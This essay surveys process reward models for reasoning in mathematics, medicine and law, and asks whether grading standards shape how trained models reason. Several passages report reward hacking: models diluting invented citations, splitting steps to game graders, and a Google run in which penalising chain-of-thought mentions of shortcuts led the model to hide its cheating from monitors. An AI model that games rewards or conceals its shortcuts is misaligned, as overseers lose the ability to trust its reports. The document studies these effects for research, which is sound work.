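Suppose four steps move the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, down to 0.1, back to 0.4, and then to 0.8. The second step is a wrong turn and the third repairs it. In the simplest version of the formula, each step's share of the penalty is proportional to the probability before the step divided by the probability after it. The wrong turn then receives 76% of the penalty, the repair 5%, and the other two steps about 10% each. So this grader barely penalizes the repair, but it also gives it no reward for progress, because the repair only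 returns the probability to 0.4.

On six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, the method shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning by 56.3% on average and raised the model's accuracy from about 42% to 46.5%. It halved the length of a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning and raised that model's accuracy from 57.8% to 59.5%, though the model did slightly worse in programming. Much of the original text was evidently unnecessary, and only 4% of the steps Li and colleagues examined produced a large gain.

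This is still only part of what resource rationality requires. The penalty treats a wrong answer to a puzzle and a wrong drug dose alike. It also penalizes a check that finds nothing wrong, since such a check hardly changes the probability of the right answer. Because training averages over many attempts, a habit of checking can survive, but only if it corrects enough answers on the training problems.

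### Are answer-based labels already an ecological standard?

Process reward models (PRMs) trained on labels based on outcomes arguably treat a shortcut as a good step if it usually leads to a correct answer. Each label records what happened on one problem, but a PRM learns from hundreds of thousands of them, so its score comes to reflect how often steps of that kind succeed, which is close to grading a habit. Such a PRM could learn that "no factor up to 11, so it is prime" usually works.

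But it would learn this for the numbers in its training problems, and competition problems contain more traps than most people's arithmetic. Those problems also have known answers, and a wrong answer is typically penalized no more than a blank one, so a bold guess is worth making. Outside the problem set, a user may prefer a model that admits it doesn't know.

Rollout labels also get Simon's other blade, the reasoner's capacity, wrong, because they reflect the capacity of the completer rather than that of the model that wrote the solution. When Yang and colleagues labelled the same 1,000 solutions with two completers, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, the labels matched on only 79% of steps, and on fewer in longer solutions. They also trained one PRM on the Qwen model's rollouts and another on their AI judge's labels, then had each choose among eight solutions. The PRM trained on the judge's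 labels was more accurate by about three points when the Qwen model had written the solutions and by eight points when the Llama model had. Labels based on one model's abilities seem to suit that model best.

A developer could get closer to the ecological standard by taking problems from real use, penalizing mistakes and time spent, and running the rollouts with the model that will do the work. But the completer and the generator would then be the same model, and Setlur and colleagues showed that progress rewards would then train it exactly as rewards for final answers do. So in reinforcement learning, a fully ecological version of these labels would add nothing beyond what grading final answers provides.

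## Do step graders follow the conventions of medicine, law and other fields?

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued that some of the standards for judging arguments are field-dependent, meaning that they vary from one field to another. Anyone who draws a conclusion from evidence relies on a warrant, a general rule that permits the inference. If a critic challenges the warrant, it needs backing. In Toulmin's example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is presumably a British subject. The warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, and its backing is nationality law. The inference from "this animal is a whale" to "it is a mammal" has the same form, but its backing is a zoological classification.

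Stephen Toulmin's argument that Harry is presumably a British subject because he was born in Bermuda isn't deductively valid, since Harry might have become an American. "Presumably" leaves room for exceptions, and judging which ones matter takes some knowledge of nationality law. A step grader trained on mathematics might therefore follow the form of a legal or medical argument without being able to tell whether its backing is sound.

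### A mathematical standard in fourteen subjects

*VersaPRM* applied a standard from mathematics to other fields almost unchanged. It used 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. A small language model wrote up to 16 solutions to each question, and a larger model then looked for the first bad step in each solution. The larger model used the same criteria for chemistry, law and history, and they were close to the criteria PRM800K used for mathematics.

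Two parts of the labelling prompt fit some of these subjects poorly. One is the rule, taken from PRM800K, that a step fails if confirming it takes long calculations or obscure references. In law, the decisive authority may be a little-known section of a statute, and a good lawyer is expected to find it.

The labeller must also fail any step that contradicts the answer key, so the labels partly measure agreement with the key. The researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with 83% of the solutions the labeller had passed and 70% of those it had failed. When they removed both the answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the prompt, they agreed with only 7% of the solutions it passed. The experiment doesn't show which removal mattered more, but without either aid the labeller could not recognise sound reasoning in these subjects.

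The researchers tested PRMs by weighted voting over 16 solutions per question. They added up the scores of the solutions that reached each answer and chose the answer with the highest total. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a plain majority vote, for a PRM trained only on PRM800K, and for VersaPRM, the same PRM after further training on the multi-subject labels.

| Subject | Majority vote | PRM trained on PRM800K | VersaPRM |
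|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | 65.4 | 68.9 |
| Physics | 58.5 | 61.5 | 64.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | 60.5 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 75.4 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Health | 63.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Economics | 62.0 | 62.4 | 64.3 |
| Law | 35.9 | 36.9 | 43.9 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| History | 49.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 |

The mathematical PRM helped in physics and chemistry, where many steps are calculations, but hardly at all in law, philosophy or history. In law, the best of four other public PRMs trained on mathematics gained only 1.3 points over a majority vote. Each subject had at most 150 questions, so a one-point gain is a question or two, and VersaPRM's 7.9-point gain in law is about 11 questions.

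Familiarity with the question format doesn't explain the improvement. The researchers trained one PRM on the mathematics portion of the new data and another on an equally large random mix of subjects. The second PRM did better, even in mathematics, where its lead was slight.

But these tests measure how often the grader picks the right answer. A grader that has learned some contract law will pick more right answers to questions about contracts, whether or not its scores reflect how a lawyer would justify them. Gains were smallest in history, and the prompt contains nothing about what historians look for in an argument, such as whether a source was close to the events or had a reason to lie.

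### What mathematical graders miss in medicine

*MedPRMBench* tests more directly whether graders detect the errors that matter to doctors. It adapts PRMBench's error classes, which came from mathematics, and adds five of its own, including missed safety checks, invented findings and too short a list of possible diagnoses. Language models inserted the errors into correct traces, and 86 physicians reviewed the results. In one trace, the solver invents a blood-test result and relies on it in later steps, but still names the right tumour.

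The benchmark's main score averages the F1 scores for identifying faulty steps and correct steps. The best of 20 prompted AI judges, GPT-5.4, scored 75.4. The best mathematical PRM scored 62.7 and found only 31.7% of the faulty steps. A PRM trained on the benchmark's training set scored 86.6.

Skill transferred much better from medicine to mathematics than from mathematics to medicine. The medical PRM was trained without any mathematical step labels, yet it scored 55.3 on ProcessBench, close to the 56.5 of a PRM trained on PRM800K. Part of the reason is probably that its medical training data also included general faults, such as contradictions and wrong numbers, whereas mathematical training data don't include medical faults such as missed allergies.

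Even the medical PRM caught some kinds of error more often than others. It found 97.5% of the steps with numerical errors, but 68.8% of those with missed safety checks and 53.4% of those with missing prerequisites. The last two are errors of omission. In "She has bacterial pneumonia, so prescribe amoxicillin", nobody has checked whether she is allergic to penicillin. A step grader can only score steps that exist, so it has to mark down the prescription because the allergy check is missing. Including traces with missed safety checks in the training data raised the share of such errors found by 20 percentage points, compared with training on the same number of other traces.

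The PRM's ability to recognise medical errors did little to help it choose answers. Using its scores to weight a vote among 64 solutions raised accuracy by at most 1.1 points over a plain majority vote. When the PRM picked the single best solution, it did worse than the plain vote in five of six tests.

An earlier medical grader, Med-PRM, checks each step against clinical guidelines and papers retrieved for the question. In *MAPLE*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) used it to score a whole trace by its worst step, reasoning that one wrong step in medicine may invalidate the conclusion. With this method, wrongly flagging a single correct step can lower the whole trace's score, and Med-PRM wrongly flags many. On *MedPRMBench*, it found 83.8% of the faulty steps but flagged so many correct ones that its overall score was 56.1.

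### Evidence-based medicine as a step reward

Evidence-based medicine means basing medical decisions on the best available research and the patient's circumstances. Its teachers divide the work into five stages: ask, acquire, appraise, apply and assess. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) turns these stages into 15 yes-or-no criteria, three for each, and uses them to train models that can search medical literature before answering.

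| Stage | Steps it applies to | One of its three criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The first step | Narrows the problem to a specific question |
| Acquire | Steps that run a search | Searches for a fact the solver has said is missing |
| Appraise | Steps that follow a successful search | Reports accurately what the cited passages state |
| Apply | Steps that follow a successful search | Compares the patients in the source with this patient |
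| Assess | The step that gives the answer | Names a trade-off, such as benefit against harm |

Several criteria have little to do with logic. One requires a citation for ruling out a diagnosis, so a solver who correctly rules one out from memory fails it. Another, meant to prevent hasty diagnosis, requires the solver to name a tempting hypothesis and then reject it. A solver who sees the right diagnosis at once can't meet this criterion, so a model could learn to invent a wrong guess just to reject it.

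The final list also reflects more than clinicians' priorities. The researchers began with 26 criteria designed with clinicians and applied them to 300 traces from another model, DeepSeek-R1. An automatic procedure then merged overlapping criteria, rewrote those that seldom applied, and removed those that nearly every trace met or nearly every trace failed. A medical expert made the final edits. Removing a criterion that every trace meets makes sense in training, because it can't separate good attempts from bad ones, but that criterion may still be an important rule of medicine.

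To compute the reward, an AI judge marks each applicable criterion 1 or 0. The program subtracts the average mark that comparable steps received on that criterion, so rare strengths earn more than common ones. If 90% of comparable steps cite their sources accurately and 10% point out a conflict between sources, accurate citation earns 0.1 and pointing out the conflict earns 0.9.

The program then combines the results into a score for step $k$ of attempt $i$:

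$$A_{i,k}=A_i^{\text{answer}}+0.05\,A_{i,k}^{\text{process}}$$

The first term compares the attempt's final answer with those of other attempts at the same question, and the second compares the step with similar steps, both in standard deviations. If half the attempts succeed, the first term is −1 for every step of a failed attempt. Being two standard deviations better than similar steps raises a step's total by only 0.1, to −0.9, so training still discourages it. The medical criteria matter most when all the attempts succeed or all of them fail, because the first term is then zero.

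Despite its small weight, the process term raised average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks from 41.0% with answer-only rewards to 47.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and from 56.5% to 61.2% for a 4-billion-parameter one. Giving one process score to the whole attempt brought almost no improvement (41.5% and 56.8%). The larger model's score for the "assess" criteria rose from 9.0 to only 19.1 out of 100.

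### Several routes through a guideline

Many clinical guidelines work like flowcharts, in which each finding determines what the doctor should do next. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (Bhatt and Zitnik, 2026) presents GUIDER, which rewards a model for following a sensible path through such a flowchart. GUIDER scores the path as a whole rather than each step separately.

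The first problem for medical step graders is that several reasoning paths can be right. British and Brazilian guidelines on chest pain take different paths to the same recommendation about troponin testing, a blood test for heart damage. A grader with only the British path would mark down a solver who followed the Brazilian one. GUIDER therefore has a model propose four paths for each patient and compares the solver's path with all of them.

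The second problem is that a valid path need not answer the question. It may end with "order a scan" when the question asks which drug to give. When Bhatt and Zitnik trained a model on annotated guideline paths as well as answers, its adherence to guidelines rose from 53.1 to 71.3, but its accuracy fell from 78.0 to 64.0. So GUIDER gives credit for the path only when the answer is right:

$$R=R_{\text{answer}}\,(1+0.2\,R_{\text{path}})$$

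Because $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 or 0, GUIDER gives careful reasoning that ends in a wrong answer the same reward as nonsensical reasoning that does, whereas FaithMed adds its process credit whether or not the answer is right. With GUIDER, the same base model scored 82.5 for accuracy and 73.5 for adherence on questions drawn mostly from cancer guidelines. GUIDER also trains the path-proposing model and the solver together, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from using several paths or from withholding credit for wrong answers.

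GUIDER is less tolerant of alternative paths than its description suggests. The path reward is

$$R_{\text{path}}=\sum_{m} w_m\, s_m\, J_m$$

where $s_m$ measures how much of a single annotated reference path the proposed path $m$ covers, $w_m$ is a weight that rises steeply with $s_m$, and $J_m$ is the word overlap between the proposed path and the solver's. Suppose there are two proposals, one covering the whole reference path and the other half of it, with coverage scores of 1 and 0.5. At the published settings, their weights are about 0.92 and 0.08. A solver who matches the first proposal exactly earns 0.92 from it. One who matches the second exactly earns about 0.04 from it, plus something for any words it shares with the first. The reference path still largely decides what counts as good.

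Word overlap is also a crude measure of medical agreement. "Start anticoagulation" and "give blood thinners" mean the same thing but score 0 because they have no words in common. The opposite instructions "start anticoagulation" and "stop anticoagulation" score 0.33 because they share one word out of three. Bhatt and Zitnik acknowledge that the measure can miss equivalent decisions that are worded differently, and suggest comparing meanings instead.

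### When the guideline is out of date

In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended daily low-dose aspirin for people in their fifties who had at least a 10% risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years and were not prone to bleeding. In 2018 three large trials in people without existing cardiovascular disease found little or no net benefit and more bleeding. The task force did not replace its recommendation until 2022.

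Suppose a 55-year-old patient in late 2018 meets the task force's criteria for aspirin. One solver writes that she should start taking it because the task force recommends it for patients like her. Another notes that the recommendation predates the new trials, weighs the risk of bleeding against the likely benefit, and concludes that she should not take aspirin routinely. The evidence better supports the second answer, even though it departs from the guideline.

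If the answer key comes from the guideline, GUIDER rewards the first solver for both the answer and the path, and gives the second no reward. VersaPRM's labeller should mark the second solver's conclusion as wrong because it contradicts the key. FaithMed's criteria give the second solver a higher score for pointing out conflicting evidence and naming a trade-off. But the answer term in its reward would usually outweigh these criteria, so FaithMed too would train the model towards the first solver's conclusion.

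Suppose someone corrects the answer key but not the guideline paths. Both methods then reward the second solver's answer. FaithMed also gives credit for the reasoning, while GUIDER gives little because the reasoning doesn't follow the old guideline path. For this patient, the answer key matters more than the choice between the two medical standards.

A grader could still have reason to reward the first solver. A doctor who abandons a guideline whenever a new trial appears will sometimes follow a trial that later proves wrong. Sticking to the guideline until a panel has weighed the new evidence may serve patients better overall, even when it gives the worse answer for this one.

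### Issue, rule, application, conclusion

Law students learn to set out an analysis in four parts. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MASLegalBench*, give the example of a filing deadline that falls on a Sunday. Suppose the court's rules move such deadlines to the next working day. The analysis would then run:

1. **Issue:** Is a document filed on Monday on time?
2. **Rule:** A deadline that falls on a weekend moves to the next working day.
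3. **Application:** The deadline fell on a Sunday, and the Monday was a working day.
4. **Conclusion:** The document was on time.

This scheme suits step grading because it defines where each step begins and ends and gives each one a different test. A grader can check whether the parties dispute the issue, whether the rule was in force at the time, and whether the rule fits the facts. Jing and colleagues assign the parts as separate tasks to different AI agents and add common sense as a fifth part. The last three parts of the example form a deduction, so a grader trained on mathematics could check them fairly easily.

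Critics object that hard legal cases can rarely be settled by deduction alone. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, warned in *The Path of the Law* (1897) against the idea that a legal system can be worked out like mathematics from general axioms. *LexIssue* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the reasons later scholars gave: rules are open to competing readings, the parties dispute the facts, and deciding which facts are relevant takes legal judgement. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart's well-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule doesn't settle whether a bicycle is a vehicle. Once a judge has decided that, the rest is deduction, so a grader that checks only the deduction would pass a ruling either way.

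Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, use the four parts only to organise their discussion, and stress that the scheme doesn't describe how judges decide. The scheme has no separate place for evidence, although weighing evidence is a large part of a trial. Judges must also reach a decision even when the law is unclear, and they follow rules about the burden of proof when the evidence is weak. By convention, a criminal court that thinks a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should acquit, even if that estimate is accurate.

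### Few legal graders score steps

The clearest example of a step grader for law is the verifier in *LegalReasoner* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), built from 58,130 Hong Kong cases. Each training label is the lowest of three scores, so that a good score on one test can't make up for a bad score on another. GPT-4 gives two of the scores, one for whether the step fits the facts and proper legal logic, and one for whether it moves towards a judgment. The third is the share of rollouts from the step that reach the court's actual decision.

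Because a step's label is the lowest of its scores, a step that rarely leads to the court's decision gets a low label even if its other scores are high. For example, a step that scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.8 for progress is labeled 0.25 if only a quarter of the rollouts from it agree with the court. A well-argued dissenting opinion would probably fail for this reason, though lawyers value dissents and later courts sometimes adopt them.

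The data also remove some of the difficulty that Holmes's successors emphasised. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 use the court's reasoning and judgment to expand each case's facts so that they would be sufficient to support the court's decision. They checked that the descriptions didn't give the result away, but a solver given these facts still has less to interpret than the judge had. The complete system, which also corrects the errors it finds, agreed with the courts in 80.27% of cases, compared with 72.37% for a fine-tuned model of the same size.

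Step-level graders for law are otherwise rare. *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) mentions one for criminal law, which grades reasoning over a network of linked legal facts. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) instructs human graders to mark every error in each premise before classifying the error in the conclusion. This keeps information about later steps that first-error labelling loses.

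Most legal rewards score the whole response. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) has an AI judge compare the response with a standard answer. The judge's instructions cover the legal syllogism (rule, facts, conclusion) and the form of citations. Cai and colleagues score the reasoning on order, completeness, correctness and lack of redundancy. They also reward writing that resembles real Chinese judgments in features such as sentence length and the frequency of conjunctions. These features are conventions of legal writing, and a response could follow them closely while getting the law wrong.

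Rewards for citing the law can go wrong in a similar way. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a reward based on the proportion of cited statutes that exist. A model that cites one real statute and one invented one scores 50%. If it adds eight more real ones, it scores 90%, even if none of them is relevant to the case. The paper found that a model could raise this reward by diluting its false citations without applying the law much better. The paper also uses a separate AI judge to score whether the cited statutes support the conclusion.

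*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes to translate law into formal rules and reward a model according to what a proof checker accepts, with a verdict on each intermediate step. This would give legal reasoning the kind of step labels that Lean provides for mathematics, without the cost of human graders. It could work well for the deadline that fell on a Sunday. But in the case of the bicycle in the park, whoever translated the rule would already have decided whether a bicycle is a vehicle, and the proof checker would apply that reading in every case.

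## Does the grading standard change how the trained model reasons?

A step grader that overlooks a patient's allergy will sometimes pick a bad solution. Training a model on that grader's scores could do more damage, because the model may adopt the grader's standard as a habit. Such habits make up a model's epistemic character, which is its stable ways of forming, stating and revising beliefs. They include how readily it guesses and whether it mentions the shortcuts it takes.

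A model's character is different from its ability. Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, the first guesses and is always wrong, while the second writes that it doesn't know. A user can trust every answer the second model gives but has to check every answer from the first. To show that a grading standard produced a habit like this, researchers would have to find it in what the generator writes on its own, preferably on unfamiliar problems and with no grader picking the best attempt.

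### Choosing solutions does not change the generator

Much of the evidence for PRMs comes from best-of-N, which doesn't change the generator. Lightman and colleagues kept one generator fixed and deliberately did not train it with reinforcement learning. Given 1,860 solutions per problem, their PRM picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an ORM and 69.6% for a majority vote. Because the generator stayed the same, this experiment can't show whether step grading changes how a model reasons. Lightman and colleagues cite DeepMind's earlier study for their claim that step grading makes models less likely to reach right answers by bad reasoning.

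### DeepMind's training comparison

Uesato and colleagues did train generators in that study, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. Some generators started from a prompt with five worked examples, while others started by imitating the human-written solutions in the dataset.

In each round of reinforcement learning that followed, the generator wrote 96 attempts at each problem and learned to imitate the ones a program selected. With final-answer rewards, the program selected attempts that reached the right answer. With ORM rewards, it selected the attempt that the ORM scored highest. With PRM rewards, the generator instead wrote 96 versions of each step, and the program selected the one scored highest by a PRM trained on human step labels.

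At test time, each generator again wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. Two raters then looked for reasoning errors in solutions with right answers. The table gives the average share of solutions in which a rater found an error, and the share in which both did.

| Starting point | Reward in training | Final choice by | Average (%) | Both raters (%) |
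|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | Final answers | Vote | 19.8 | 7.9 |
| Worked examples | Final answers | ORM | 12.4 | 2.1 |
| Worked examples | ORM | ORM | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Human solutions | None | Vote | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| Human solutions | None | ORM | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| Human solutions | None | PRM | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Human solutions | Final answers | Vote | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| Human solutions | Final answers | ORM | 3.7 | 0.5 |
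| Human solutions | ORM | ORM | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| Human solutions | PRM | PRM | 3.8 | 0.5 |

Uesato and colleagues conclude that a low rate of reasoning errors requires step feedback or a reward model that imitates it. They write that every model trained directly on final answers had a high rate, at best 12.4%, compared with 3.8% for the model trained on PRM scores. That claim is true of the generators that started from worked examples, but their table also includes a generator that started from human solutions, was trained on final answers, and had an error rate of only 3.7% when an ORM chose its solutions.

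That result suggests that the reward mattered less than the generator's starting point and how the final solution was selected. When a vote replaced the ORM, the same generator's rate was 12.1%, so most of the improvement came from selection. A generator trained only to imitate human solutions, without reinforcement learning, reached 3.5% when the PRM selected the solution. Also training the generator on PRM scores gave 3.8%, which is no better.

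Training on PRM scores may still have reduced the generator's own reasoning errors. Uesato and colleagues can't tell, because for generators trained with reward models, they measured these errors only in solutions that a reward model had selected. The human solutions also set a standard by showing how GSM8K's writers laid out their work, and the generator may have learned more about good steps from copying them than from the rewards.

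The best evidence that the reward affects reasoning comes from the generators that started from worked examples. Replacing final-answer rewards with ORM scores cut their average error rate from 12.4% to 5.5%. The ORM was trained only on final-answer labels, yet its predictions matched the human step labels on 85% of steps and the final-answer labels on 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer. So on these problems, a grader trained on final answers seems to have rewarded correct steps.

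Even this evidence is shaky, because the whole improvement was in errors that only one rater found. The rate of errors that both raters found was 2.1% with final-answer rewards and 2.6% with ORM scores.

### Longer traces and smaller steps

Later experiments show more clearly that step rewards can change how a model writes, often in unwanted ways. *Linking Process to Outcome* trained the same 7-billion-parameter generator with three step graders, all of which had learned from Math-Shepherd's answer-based labels. One was a standard PRM, one learned to rank neighbouring steps, and one was the paper's own conditional grader, which estimates the chance $h(t)$ that the reasoning goes wrong at step $t$.

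With the standard PRM and the ranking grader, rewards rose while accuracy fell, as the generator learned to write very long, repetitive solutions. This didn't happen with the conditional grader. The generator trained with it solved 77.8% of a set of MATH problems, compared with 71.6% for the standard PRM and 76.2% for final-answer rewards alone.

The sign of the rewards may explain part of the difference. If a generator's reward is the sum of its step scores, ten steps at 0.9 total 9, and repeating them adds another 9. The conditional grader instead gives each step a reward of $\log(1-h(t))$, which is never above zero, so repetition can't raise the total. The researchers credit the close link between their step rewards and the final answer. Either way, the three graders learned from the same labelled solutions, so a developer can change a model's habits by changing the reward formula, without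 collecting new judgements about good reasoning.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, found a subtler kind of padding. They used the Qwen team's PRM only to locate the first error in a wrong solution, and gave half of the full reward to everything before it. The generator responded by splitting its steps. If a long step contains three correct calculations and then a slip, the whole step counts as the first error and earns nothing, but splitting it into four steps earns a reward for the three correct calculations.

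OpenAI's 30-second rule also favours small steps, but here the preference came only from where the reward stopped. Liu and colleagues greatly reduced the splitting by withholding the reward from a stretch just before the error that was as long as the question. With this change, each of three generators averaged 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points higher accuracy on eight benchmarks than with final-answer rewards. A simpler method, which mixed the average PRM score into the reward, did worse than final-answer rewards alone for all three.

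Developers can also use step rewards to shorten reasoning. A stepwise length penalty from Li and colleagues more than halved the length of one model's reasoning and slightly raised its accuracy. Experiments link step rewards more firmly to length than to any other reasoning habit, probably because length is the easiest to measure.

### Avoiding steps that might fail

A grader that rewards correct steps could train a model to avoid attempts that might fail. Suppose a solver can either try an approach that would finish the problem and has a 40% chance of being right, or restate the question and stop. If only a right answer earns a point, trying earns 0.4 points on average and restating earns none. If the reward also includes the natural logarithm of the PRM's probability that the step is correct, an attempt scored at 0.4 loses 0.92, which brings its average reward down to −0.52. A restatement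 scored at 0.99 loses only 0.01, so restating becomes the better choice.

Uesato and colleagues make the same point in general terms: a generator that maximises the PRM's score will usually pick the step least likely to add a mistake. Their own generator still answered problems after training on PRM scores, and its error rate without selection among attempts fell from 41.1% to 34.4%. But grade-school problems rarely require a risky step, so this is a weak test of whether such training makes a generator too cautious.

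Two results described earlier show models favoring safe steps under other rewards. Setlur and colleagues' generator only rephrased the question when the reward was a strong completer's chance of success. In *CRoS*, a reward that accidentally discouraged corrections made the model explore far less than it did under answer-only rewards. Neither experiment compared a strict standard of correctness with a tolerant one, so the effect of strictness remains an inference.

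Rewarding partial success may help a model keep a wider range of approaches. Liu and colleagues examined 3,000 wrong solutions and found that 88% began with at least one correct step. When rewards depend only on the final answer, training discourages those correct steps along with the mistakes that follow. With their method of rewarding partial success, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts at an AIME problem was right rose from 49.9% to 53.4% for one generator, from 53.3% to 59.9% for another and from 68.1% to 70.6% for the third. The generators may have improved because they kept a wider range of approaches, though they may simply have become better at each one.

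In another of their tests, a generator failed all 32 attempts at eight of 30 AIME problems, but solved each at least once when it continued from the sound part of a failed attempt. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator often starts well and then goes wrong. The result is less convincing than it looks because the generator had 32 more tries from each sound beginning, so some of these successes may have come from the extra attempts.

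### Correcting mistakes

*Linking Process to Outcome* also counted phrases such as "rethink" and "let's check" during training. Their rate per 1,000 tokens rose steadily with the conditional grader and changed little with the other two.

The conditional grader's standard could explain this. Its training ignores mistakes in solutions that reach the right answer, so the grader should barely penalize a generator that makes a mistake and repairs it. But the other two generators had begun to repeat themselves, which could have kept their rates low however their graders scored corrections. A model can also write "let's check" without checking anything.

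Xie and colleagues' results on rubrics are easier to interpret. Moving the rewards from whole responses to single steps nearly halved repeated self-correction on one benchmark. The criteria for good reasoning were identical, so the reduction came from rewarding single steps instead of whole responses.

### Saying "unknown"

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole et al., 2025) studied a standard close to deductive validity, under which a model should answer only if the answer follows from the stated premises, and otherwise say "Unknown". Each problem gives the price of one restaurant dish and a chain of comparisons between dishes, then asks for the price of another dish. In half the problems, the researchers removed a link in the chain so that the answer no longer followed from the premises.

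Training rewarded only the models' final answers and used no step grader. The table gives the percentage of correct responses for two of the models, counting "Unknown" as correct when the question has no answer.

| Training | 3B, answerable | 3B, unanswerable | 1.7B, answerable | 1.7B, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 18.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Final-answer rewards | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
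| Final-answer rewards, easier problems first | 99.0 | 89.2 | 94.9 | 99.3 |
| Final-answer rewards with a correct derivation added | 39.4 | 91.9 | 99.3 | 99.3 |

When rewarded only for final answers, both models learned to answer "Unknown" every time. This is understandable, since they could solve almost none of the problems and "Unknown" was correct for half of them. They would have scored as perfectly honest on a test containing only unanswerable questions.

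The third row shows that final-answer rewards do not always produce this habit. Models that first practised on easier problems could earn rewards by solving them, and then learned to tell the two kinds of question apart. A third model, with 0.6 billion parameters, went back to writing "Unknown" every time even after practising on the easier problems. So the same standard produced opposite habits, depending on what the model could already do.

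Liu and colleagues proposed the method in the last row, which adds a correct derivation to each group of attempts the model learns from. Each derivation follows every chain of comparisons, ending with the one that reaches the answer, so it demonstrates a thorough search. Because the method grades whole attempts, it doesn't show how a step grader would affect abstention. Sin and colleagues report the most relevant result on step rewards: after a simulator had scored each of their agents' actions, the agents almost never answered when the evidence was insufficient.

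There is less evidence on calibration. When Uesato and colleagues let their system decline the 30% of problems on which its chosen solution had the lowest PRM score, its error rate fell from 14.1% on all problems to 2.7% on those it answered. But the PRM identified the doubtful answers. The generator had not learned to do so, and without the PRM it would give users a confident answer to every problem. Qiu and colleagues found that training a model to imitate a Bayesian reasoner can improve its beliefs, but this doesn't show how grading steps for validity or utility affects calibration.

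### Taking shortcuts without mentioning them

The best evidence on how grading affects candour comes from a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). A shortcut is a way to earn the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes the tests but does nothing else. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

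Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail. The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often the model used terms related to cheating, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became roughly 126 by the end. The number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46, while the number mentioned fell only from about 89 to about 80. Someone who monitored the reasoning by searching for such mentions would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts, even though the total had risen.

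In a comparable run after Google had hidden the model's thoughts, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in the first run. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra cheating, because models can learn to exploit their rewards without such a penalty.

Hardly anyone would object to the standard behind the penalty, that a model shouldn't cheat. But the model could avoid the penalty either by no longer taking the shortcut or by no longer admitting to it. Any step grader that marks down an admitted fault, and whose scores feed into training, gives the model the same two options.

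A model could learn to hide doubt as well as cheating. Suppose a solver writes "487 is probably prime, though I have only checked factors up to 11". A strict grader may fail this step because the solver admits to an incomplete check. If the same grader passes "487 is prime" because the statement is true, a model trained on its scores would learn to leave out the doubt. No experiment described here has tested this, but Google's run makes it a reasonable worry.

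### Why laboratories use or avoid step rewards

Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. It is concerned that such penalties would stop people from seeing what the model is doing, even if the grader applied a sensible standard.

OpenAI's and DeepMind's early papers argue the opposite, that grading steps keeps reasoning understandable. Uesato and colleagues add that an assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction could learn to steer users towards wishes that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action on its merits, the assistant earns nothing for changing what they want later. This works only if users understand the actions well enough to rate them. Uesato and colleagues consider outcome rewards more practical for tasks such as laying out a computer chip, where power use and area are easy to measure but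 few people can judge a single design decision.

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model listed PRMs among the company's unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek found that steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to label reliably, and it expected a model trained against a PRM to learn to exploit the PRM. It still thought PRMs were useful for choosing among finished answers. At Tencent, Liu and colleagues kept the PRM in training but used it only to find the first error, because there is no agreed correct value for a step's exact score.

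Google's objection applies to any grader that penalises what a model writes, even if the grader is perfectly accurate. DeepSeek's and Tencent's objections would be much weaker if graders became more reliable.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained one generator under graders that differed only in their standard of good reasoning. *Linking Process to Outcome* comes closest, but it mainly varied the formula that turns labels into rewards. Experiments show that rewards can change the length of a model's responses, its use of "Unknown" and its mentions of shortcuts. It is still an inference that a strict standard of correctness makes a model timid or badly calibrated.

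Researchers already have much of what they need to test whether the grading standard changes how the trained model reasons. The Qwen team trained two PRMs on the same solutions, one with rollout labels and the other with an AI judge's labels. The next step would be to train three copies of one generator, one on each PRM's scores and the third only on final answers. All three would need the same problems, the same number of updates and the same reward formula.

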